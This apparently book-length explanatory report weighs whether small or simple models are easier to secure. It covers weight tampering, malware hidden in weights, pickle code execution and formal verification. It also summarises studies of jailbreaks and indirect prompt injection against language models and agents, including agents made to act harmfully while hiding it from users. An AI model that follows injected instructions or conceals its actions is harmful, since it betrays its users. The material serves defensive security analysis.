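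A fingerprint protects a large file as well as a small one, but a small model is easier to keep checking. The bank can check the fingerprint of its model's 44 bytes before every decision. It can also keep three copies, 132 bytes in total, and use whichever value at least two of them agree on. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so at a gigabyte per second a full check takes more than two minutes. That is acceptable when the model is loaded but not before every answer, and a check at loading misses any bit that flips in memory afterwards.

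A reviewer can also read 11 coefficients by eye and would immediately notice a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸, though an automatic limit on the size of weights would catch that in a network too. But flipping the last exponent bit of 0.5 instead of the first turns it into 1, which looks like a reasonable weight to anyone who doesn't have the original. The attack in *SBFA* likewise kept the altered weight within the normal range for its layer. A fingerprint would catch both changes, but it can't show that the model was sound when the owner recorded the fingerprint. It would still match if, for example, poisoned training data had already planted a backdoor.

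Developers can also limit the damage from undetected flips. Hong and colleagues capped the values that hidden units pass on. A fixed cap of 6 cut the vulnerable share of the image network AlexNet from 47% to 3%, but reduced its accuracy from 57% to 40%. Setting each layer's cap at the largest value seen on ordinary images left accuracy unchanged and still reduced the vulnerable share to 5%. The bank could similarly cap how much each fact adds to or subtracts from the score.

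### Data hidden in the weights

Attackers can also change parameters to smuggle data. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte AlexNet, and the network lost no more than 1% of its accuracy. None of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it. The method overwrites weights that have little effect on the network's output. Another method overwrites only the last digits of each weight, because training sets the weights far more precisely than most models need.

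*On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) measured how many of these last bits could be overwritten before accuracy dropped by 1%. The table includes its results for three models, plus estimates for the bank's model and the 50,000-word spam filter. The estimates assume the same 22 bits per weight as the paper's logistic regression.

| Model | Weights | Usable bits per weight | Room for hidden data |
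|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's logistic regression | 11 | 22 | 30 bytes |
| Logistic regression, ten malware families | 2,560 | 22 | 7 kilobytes |
| Neural network, same task | 34,148 | 19 | 81 kilobytes |
| Linear spam filter | 50,001 | 22 | 138 kilobytes |
| Inception V3, an image network | 24 million | 14 to 25 | 45 megabytes |

Linear models and neural networks have a similar number of usable bits per weight, so the room for hidden data depends mostly on the number of weights. The NCSC's warning about malware in spare capacity therefore also applies to large linear models. Thirty bytes of spare capacity could hold a password or a short web address, but probably not a useful program.

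Hidden malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so the attacker also needs a way to run code on the victim's machine. The attacker uses the model to get most of the malware past security scanners. An owner can destroy data hidden in the last bits of the weights by overwriting them with random bits, which should affect accuracy no more than the hidden data did. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest storing weights with fewer bits, since 16 bits would be enough for the models they tested and 8 for some of them.

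### Model files that run code

A model file can be dangerous even if every parameter in it is correct. Many developers save models in pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Anyone who controls those instructions can make the computer run code of their choice (*PickleFuzzer*, 2026). Despite security warnings, monthly downloads from pickle-based model collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Hugging Face scans pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones.

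A pickled linear regression is as dangerous as a pickled network, because harmful instructions in the file run when it is loaded, before the model makes a prediction. The bank can avoid pickle by writing its model as a text file with ten named weights and a constant. A short program can read the 11 numbers, reject anything that isn't a number and compute the weighted sum. Developers can store a network's weights as plain data too, in formats such as safetensors, but they normally still need a machine learning library to run the network.

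That library may itself have flaws. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) selected eight published vulnerabilities to test attacks through model files. Seven were in the library Keras and took effect when it loaded a model. The eighth was in PyTorch and took effect when the model ran.

### Vulnerabilities in machine learning libraries

Larger surveys have found many more flaws. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017) examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch and reported vulnerabilities, 15 of which received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It also highlighted how much other software these libraries depend on, since a flaw in any of it can expose the model. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities from CVE and from open-source tools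 including TensorFlow, Caffe, OpenCV, Keras and PyTorch.

Comparing that figure with a count for scikit-learn, a library that developers often use for linear models, could mislead, because such counts also depend on how many people look for flaws and how carefully each project reports them. A widely studied library can have a longer list of reported flaws than an obscure one because researchers have found and fixed more of them.

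Exposure to flaws in machine learning libraries depends on the software rather than the model, since a linear regression can run in TensorFlow too. The bank can avoid these flaws by running its model without such a library, which removes a lot of code that an attacker could otherwise reach. It could do the same with the 193-parameter network, which needs only 17 weighted sums and 16 "max" steps. This stops being practical when a model is so large that it needs a graphics processor and specialised software. A model that large is also exposed to attacks on the processor's memory.

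## Checking a model by proof and by inspection

The owner of a small model may be able to find out exactly how exposed it is, even when it is no harder to attack than a large one. This is the best argument for simple models, and it is the benefit expected from Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism. An owner can try to prove that no change of a given size to an input alters a decision, or read the model and judge whether it makes sense. Linear models make the proof trivial and the reading easier, but people who want to game the model can also read it.

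### The smallest change that flips a decision

An attacker with a budget of ε can shift a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖_q, so the smallest change that flips a decision is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

Suppose the bank's ten weights have absolute values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and an applicant is refused with a score of 0.6. The absolute weights add up to 3, so changing every fact by just over 0.2 in the applicant's favor gets the loan approved. An applicant who changes only the fact with the largest weight has to change it by 0.75. If the applicant controls only four facts, with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, each has to change by about 0.86.

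The bank can repeat this for a million past applicants in about a second to learn exactly what share of its decisions an attacker with a given budget could flip. With more than two classes, the owner applies the formula to the gap between the winning score and each rival score, and takes the smallest result. If some facts have natural limits (nobody has a negative age), the formula may understate the true distance, but it won't overstate it.

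### Why networks are harder

For any fixed pattern of on and off hidden units, a network built from "max" steps is linear, so an owner can check it with standard methods for linear problems. But if m units could each be on or off, there are up to 2^m patterns. The bank's 16-unit network has at most 65,536, few enough to check one by one. The networks in ACAS Xu, a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions, have 300 units each, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns per network.

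*Reluplex* (2017) proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time for every network. Verification is hard because a logic puzzle with v true-or-false variables and c conditions can be turned into a network with one layer of c + 2v hidden units, which produces a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

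NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier. The Reluplex method handled ACAS Xu networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only when necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) reports that this splitting is often unnecessary.

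### Bounds and branches

The best current tools avoid checking most of the patterns by calculating limits on a network's output. For example, the owner of the two-unit network from earlier, z = 5 max(0, x − 0.4) − 5 max(0, x − 0.6), might want to prove that z stays above −0.1 for every x from 0.3 to 0.9.

The crudest method finds a range for each unit separately. The first unit's output is between 0 and 0.5 and the second's between 0 and 0.3, so z is at least 0 − 5 × 0.3 = −1.5. This limit is much too low because it combines the first unit's output at x = 0.3 with the second's at x = 0.9.

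Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formula and replaces each "max" step with a straight line that lies above or below it. Over this range, the first unit's output is at least 0.5(x − 0.4) and the second's is at most 0.5(x − 0.3), so

z ≥ 2.5(x − 0.4) − 2.5(x − 0.3) = −0.25

That is closer, but it still doesn't prove the claim. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem at x = 0.6, where the second unit turns on. Below 0.6 the second unit is off, and z is five times the first unit's output, which is never negative. Above 0.6 both units are on and z is exactly 1. The two cases prove that z never falls below 0.

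One split was enough here, but in a large network each split can double the number of cases. Tools therefore adjust the slopes of the lines to get the tightest limits they can before they split again.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Time limits included 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for several sets of image problems and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. For VGG-16, the largest network, tools had six hours for 18 problems, an average of 20 minutes per problem.

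The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 94% of the problems, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately basic tool that used linear bounds without branching produced 544 proofs.

The 94% is a poor guide to networks in general, because people propose problems that the tools have some chance of solving. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformer problems use networks with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because larger ones are hard to verify.

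Kaulen ran a better test of the effect of size. He trained six image networks in a way that makes verification easier, then tried to verify each one on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The attacker could change every colour value by the amount shown.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved correct under attack | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
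| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In the first pair, the wider network was more accurate, but the tool proved fewer of its answers safe and ran out of time more than twice as often. Answers on the unresolved images may or may not be safe, so true accuracy under attack is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard one. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust. For two linear classifiers, the formula would show this almost instantly.

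How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. ReluSplitter, the program that produced one set of problems, makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It turns units that never switch within the allowed range into units that might. A supplier with something to hide could presumably use the same method.

The owner also has to trust the verification tool. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run on rounded numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold in practice. A longer-term goal of the competition is for tools to output proofs that other software can check. A linear model can be verified with a one-line program, which gives it a large advantage by the standard of economy of mechanism.

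### Forests of simple trees

A single decision tree is also easy to verify. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, so the owner only has to measure the distance to the nearest box with a different answer. Adding up the outputs of many trees makes the problem NP-complete, as *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proved.

The proof again uses logic puzzles, turning each condition, such as "A or not B or C", into a tree with three yes-or-no tests. With T conditions, each tree outputs 1 when its condition holds and −T when it fails. The outputs add up to T if every condition holds and to at most −1 otherwise, so finding an input with a positive total solves the puzzle. A person could read any one of these trees in seconds, but reading a single tree wouldn't show what they do together.

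The paper adds that the forests developers actually train may be easier to evade than the worst case, and it gives an algorithm that finds the smallest evasion exactly. Still, an owner who picks a random forest because it is a "classical" method can't count on a quick proof.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, but it works for networks that are far too large to verify exactly. The owner makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. *Position* (2025) gives the distance within which the answer can't change, measured in the ℓ2 norm, as

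r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is 0.32.

The number of parameters affects only how long each run takes, but smoothing needs many runs because the owner has to estimate the probabilities from samples and allow for sampling error. If 200 noisy copies all get the same answer, the owner can be 99.9% confident of a distance of about 0.46. If 100,000 copies all agree, the distance is about 0.95, so 500 times as much computing roughly doubles the guaranteed distance.

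Noise also lowers accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 by certified accuracy, the share of images that a method classifies correctly with a guarantee. For changes of up to 0.5 in the ℓ1 norm, the best older method reached 69.8% with a network trained on noisy images, and 29.2% for changes of up to 3. With ordinary training, no older method did much better than chance. The paper's own method scores 86.1% and 81.0%, but it treats the network as linear around each input. Its guarantees are only as good as that approximation, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the older methods' scores.

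Smoothing can also shrink the regions a classifier assigns to particular classes, which lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others, according to work cited in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025). The guarantees tend to be cautious. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points higher than certified accuracy. However, the researchers developed their attacks on a different model, so weak attacks may explain part of the gap.

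### What a proof leaves out

A proof can just as easily show that a model is fragile. The owner of the logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s could have used the formula to prove how badly the model fails under attack, but the proof would not have helped fix it.

A proof also covers only the kind of change it describes. Even if no change of 2/255 per colour value can fool a network, rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object still may. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and notes that smoothing's guarantees apply to changes added to the input. For the bank, a proof about slightly misstated incomes doesn't cover an applicant who invents an employer. Robustness also doesn't make a decision right, since a model that refuses every applicant is perfectly robust.

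The gap between what is proved and what an attacker might try can be wide when the verified model is only the last step of a longer process. In one set of competition problems, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the sentence using 30 of those numbers. The verification tools try to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence. An attacker's new rewording may produce numbers outside the box, which the proof does not cover.

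### Reading the coefficients

Reading a model can reveal problems that a robustness proof would miss, such as a weight with the wrong sign or a feature that shouldn't be there. In a linear model, each coefficient gives the effect of raising one feature by one unit while the others stay fixed.

Companies often keep a complex model and use a simpler one to explain its decisions. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the complex model would make that model unnecessary. For high-stakes decisions, she wanted models that people can read directly. Her argument matters for security too, because an attacker may use the inputs on which an explanation is wrong.

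Coefficients become misleading when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the bank records both an applicant's stated income and the income implied by deposits, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two typically differ by 0.05. Coefficients of 1 and 0 then give almost the same scores as coefficients of 3 and −2, with a typical difference of 0.1. Training could produce either pair, because a correlation this strong makes the uncertainty in each coefficient about 20 times larger than if the features were uncorrelated. A reviewer who saw the −2 might conclude that larger deposits lower the score.

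An attacker who can move each income figure by ε can shift the score by ε with the first pair of weights and by 5ε with the second, even though the two models score genuine applicants nearly identically. Ridge regularisation would push the weights towards 0.5 each, making the model easier to read and safer.

Long chains of processing also make coefficients harder to interpret. If the bank adds squares and products of its ten facts, the effect of income depends on 11 coefficients and on the applicant's other answers. Few people would read all 50,001 parameters of the spam filter. Even someone who reads every weight in a model can't find behaviour that a supplier has hidden in random features, as with the undetectable backdoors.

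### Gaming a readable rule in Kenya

A bank can let its own staff read a model without publishing it. The NCSC recommends giving maintainers more detail about a model's outputs than ordinary users get. But anyone who can send the bank's model 11 queries and see the probabilities it returns can work out its weights. Privacy law may also require some disclosure. The EU's data protection rules, for example, entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

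*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment on what happens when people can see the rule used to judge them. The researchers gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. The app imitated those that lenders in Kenya use to set credit limits. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered weekly payments instead. One challenge promised participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income.

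Each guess came from a weighted sum of up to three features. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to learn only the goal or to also see the weights and get a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The standard rule for guessing income gave positive weights to outgoing calls and incoming texts and a negative weight to outgoing texts. Participants who knew only the goal tended to do the opposite, making fewer calls and sending more texts. Those who saw the weights made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts a week, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out chance.

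Across rules for income, intelligence and phone activity, revealing the weights raised the standard rules' typical error from $4.00 to $4.93, or 23%.

Björkegren and colleagues also designed rules that allow for gaming. In earlier weeks, they had paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, such as 3 shillings for every text sent, to estimate how costly each was to change. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and changing it by m costs a person cm²/2, the most profitable change is m = β/c. The researchers then chose the weights that minimise the error after everyone has responded, which is the average of

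(y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²

where x is a person's normal behaviour, y is the correct payment and C contains the costs. Ordinary least squares is the special case in which changing behaviour is infinitely costly.

Texting was much easier to change than calling. With the estimated cost of 0.035, the standard rule's penalty of 0.395 cents per outgoing text should lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The resistant rule cut the penalty to 0.107 cents, which should lead to about three fewer. When participants could see the resistant rules, the typical error was $4.31, only 8% higher than with the standard rules kept secret.

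These results are suggestive, but the rules were weak predictors to begin with. The three-feature rules explained less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence. Each error figure for the revealed rules is also based on fewer than 260 weekly results. The figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, since retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

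The experiment didn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show whether people would have gamed a complex model less. But complicated features, such as how much call length varies, were harder to manipulate than simple ones, such as average call length. An owner may therefore have to choose between features that are easy to understand and features that are hard to fake.

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them as people adapt, much as Lowd and Meek did with their spam filter. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a case chosen to show how standard methods can fail. Retraining on all past data took more than a thousand rounds to get close to the best rule. When they retrained on only the latest data, the model never settled and kept switching between relying heavily on an easily faked feature and largely ignoring it.

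Few banks could run a field experiment to measure the cost of faking each feature, but asking people may be good enough. The researchers surveyed 177 experts and others, including academics and online workers, about how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their answers implied costs that were too low overall but correlated with the measured costs at 0.75. The bank could ask its loan officers which of the ten facts are easiest to fake and put less weight on those.

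## Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Suppose the bank also wants software to read applicants' letters and bank statements and answer staff questions about them. A linear model can't do this, so the bank will probably use a language model, and even a small one has hundreds of millions of parameters. Nobody can review that many or prove much about how the model will behave. The common advice could still be useful if a model with 1 billion parameters were easier to secure than one with 100 billion. Size made little difference to poisoning, and larger models memorised more of their training text, but neither result shows how a finished model responds to text from an attacker.

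In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, for example by answering a harmful request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of doing its assigned task. The injection is indirect if the text is in material the model reads while working, such as a letter attached to a loan application.

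### The same task at different sizes

Chat models of different sizes are hard to compare because their safety training often differs too. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided most of this problem by turning language models into classifiers. They used ten Pythia models, all trained on the same text, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task, such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review was positive, and measured how often an attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

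On film reviews, a gradient-based attack made the smallest Pythia model get wrong nearly all of the examples it had classified correctly, compared with less than 20% for the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words. With Qwen2.5, larger models seemed harder to attack on two of four tasks.

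Extra size may make a model harder to attack mainly where it also makes the model more accurate. The largest Pythia model was more accurate than the smallest on film reviews (95.5% against 86.1%), while on spam even the smallest was right 98% of the time. Experiments on network traffic and photographs suggested the same. But on the word-length task, the largest model was more accurate without being more robust.

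### Attack and defence as computing grows

Adversarial training had a larger and more reliable effect than size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

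The larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing that the total was higher. A developer would therefore do better with a small model if computing power is limited, or a large one if attacked examples are scarce. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attack text appeared slightly earlier in a message than it had during training, but no model resisted them well when the text was at the beginning.

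Howe and colleagues then compared how much computing each side needs to keep the attack success rate at 2%. When the defender doubles the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker can maintain that rate with less than twice as much computing as before. If, for example, the attacker's computing needs grew with the square root of the defender's training, doubling the training would raise those needs by only 41%. The defender would have to quadruple the training to double them.

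The attacker had this advantage at every size tested, but it shrank as the models grew. If the trend continues, a large enough model could eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and one kind of defence.

### Safety training at a fixed size

Larger models did prove steadily harder to attack in one of Howe and colleagues' tests, where Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. These models had already had safety training, unlike those in most of the classification tasks. The researchers suspect that larger models learn more from each example of such training, so the result may depend on size and training together.

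*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model saved at successive stages of training. Each attack had up to ten steps to get a model to comply with each of 200 harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Gradient-based attack | Attack using another language model | Attack using ready-made templates |
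|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, before chat training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after imitating example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after learning which answers people prefer | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Making Qwen2.5 fourteen times larger reduced the template attack's success rate by five percentage points. Tulu 3 stayed the same size, but the attack's success rate fell by 50 points after one stage of training and rose by 40 over the next two, which produced the final version, the one developers normally release. A difference in attack success rates between two chat models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size if their training also differs.

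Even training designed to improve safety can have mixed effects. The attack that uses another language model succeeded 75% of the time against a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with extra safety training, down from 98% against the original. But the gradient-based attack succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much for the largest Qwen2.5 model as for the smallest. Most of that increase comes from running a model with fourteen times as many parameters, so it doesn't mean that the larger model resisted each attempt much better. The template attack needed only 2.8 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest.

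Size helped most against the gradient-based attack, which requires access to the model's parameters. A company can largely prevent this attack by keeping the model on its own servers, though attack text developed on another model still worked against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 15% of the time. Size helped least against attacks that only require sending the model messages.

### Mixed results within model families

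Reward models allow a comparison between sizes with fewer differences in training. A reward model scores a chat model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chat model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested a family of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models' developer trained them on 26 million comparisons between answers and, as far as the researchers know, did no adversarial training.

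The experiment used 100 prompts on which every model scored the good answer higher than the bad ones. An attack succeeded if edits to a bad answer raised its score above the good answer's. In the last column, an attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised that answer's score.

| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
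|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most resistant to all three kinds of edit, although the 8-billion-parameter model was meant to be the most capable. The largest model was about four times as likely as the smallest to reward an irrelevant sentence, though it rarely did so. The models started from two different generations of Llama, which may account for some of the difference. Safety training is unlikely to explain it, since these models score answers instead of deciding whether to refuse a request.

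Tamber and colleagues used long searches because short ones can make a model look much safer than it is. In a separate test on an adversarially trained search model, attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the attacker's search was short and 78% of the time when it was longer. A ranking of small and large models could also depend on how long the attacker searches.

Results for prompt injection are also uneven. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 480 prompts. Among the sizes that did the ordinary task well, attacks succeeded most often against the 7-billion-parameter model, at 47.0%, compared with 42.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers had compressed the larger model to 4-bit weights, so this small difference may not be due to size. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did the ordinary task about as well, but attacks on it succeeded only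 27.1% of the time. Changing the model family affected the success rate more than doubling the number of parameters did.

Other evidence favours larger models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested Qwen3 models that find relevant documents for a search. Planting misleading passages in the document collection generally worked less well against larger models, though on one dataset the 4-billion-parameter model resisted the attack slightly better than the 8-billion one. The paper recommends using size as a guide to robustness only within the same model family.

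*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues from theory that greater capacity makes a model more robust when it learns a task from examples in its prompt. Its experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters support this, most clearly on a safety task. But models that got less than 70% of untampered questions right withstood almost no tampering, whatever their size. Larger models may therefore be more robust partly because they are better at the task. A 1.3-billion-parameter model from another family also withstood less tampering than one with 590 million parameters and half as many layers.

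A model's size doesn't reliably predict even how well it handles harmless changes in wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten chat models on the same questions presented in different ways and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. On one task, the gap was slightly larger for the larger models, but the correlation was 0.26, which could easily be chance with only ten models. All ten had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger ones.

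### When the comparison itself is uneven

One study seemed to show that larger models are more fragile. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) changed words in 285 multiple-choice questions while trying to preserve their meaning. A Llama model with 11 billion parameters lost 17 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 8 points for the 3-billion-parameter version and 3 points for the 1-billion-parameter version.

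But the researchers had chosen the changes to fool the largest model. When they targeted the 3-billion-parameter model instead, it also lost 17 points, so the damage seems to depend mainly on which model the attacker targets. In the Qwen2 family, though, the 7-billion-parameter model was the target but lost less accuracy than the 1.5-billion-parameter one (5 points against 7).

Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a rule that favoured changes which fooled the target but not the smaller model. With this rule, the larger Qwen2 model lost 16 points and the smaller one gained 4. This shows that someone can rig a benchmark against a particular model, but it isn't evidence that small models are more robust, because the rule selected for that result.

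In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) disguised harmful requests with unusual characters and encodings. Differences between developers complicate the size comparison more in this study. The table shows the average attack success rate across four kinds of disguise.

| Model | Parameters | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 58.0% |
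| Mistral | 7 billion | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 billion | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 64.0% |

The table doesn't support a simple rule about size, but it can't rule out a benefit from size either, because the models come from several developers with different approaches to safety training. Even the DeepSeek models differ in more than size. DeepSeek made these versions by training other developers' models to imitate its own, and the 8-billion-parameter one started from a different model series than the other three. Sarabamoun also used only ten underlying requests and judged success partly by keywords, so small differences between models mean little.

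*RIPA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, acknowledges the same problem. Every type of prompt injection succeeded in all 100 of its runs against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one type always failed and two others always succeeded. The researchers tested only one model of each size and caution that they couldn't separate the effect of size from the effects of model family and safety training. They conclude only that size alone doesn't make a model robust, which one vulnerable large model is enough to show.

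How hard a language model is to attack also depends on the attacker's model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable model is therefore harder to jailbreak for an attacker with a given model, but this advantage is temporary. If the bank keeps the same model for five years, attackers will be able to use better models against it each year.

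### Agents in public competitions

Laboratory tests use a few fixed attacks, whereas people competing for a prize can invent new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from leading developers. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use simulated tools such as a shopping service or a database of medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break rules in 44 scenarios, and every model did so repeatedly.

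The organisers found only a limited link between robustness and size or capability. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack. Giving models longer to reason before answering helped one slightly and another hardly at all.

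These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because developers rarely disclose parameter counts or details of safety training. Participants also put different amounts of effort into each model, and the organisers warn that o3's success rate may be inflated because it was added late.

The competition's organisers later built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one attempt, the attacks made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, they made most models break the rules in nearly all of the scenarios. The rates are high partly because the organisers had selected attacks that worked. But the attacks also worked on models that hadn't been in the competition, and attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too.

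*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Across 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. These rates can't be compared directly with those of 2025 because the goal was harder, but they differ 17-fold among models that were all among the most capable of their time.

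A low success rate can still be a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and 39% in 100. At 8.5% per attempt, the chances are about 59% and more than 99.9%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, since attackers learn from failures and sometimes repeat an approach that can't work, but the calculation shows why the bank should also limit how often someone can try.

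### What capability adds to the attack surface

More capable models often accept more kinds of input, and each kind gives an attacker another way in. The bank's logistic regression accepts ten numbers. A language model that reads applications may also accept letters, web pages and scanned documents, and attackers can hide instructions in any of them, including the pixels of an image. A robot's input includes whatever its sensors pick up.

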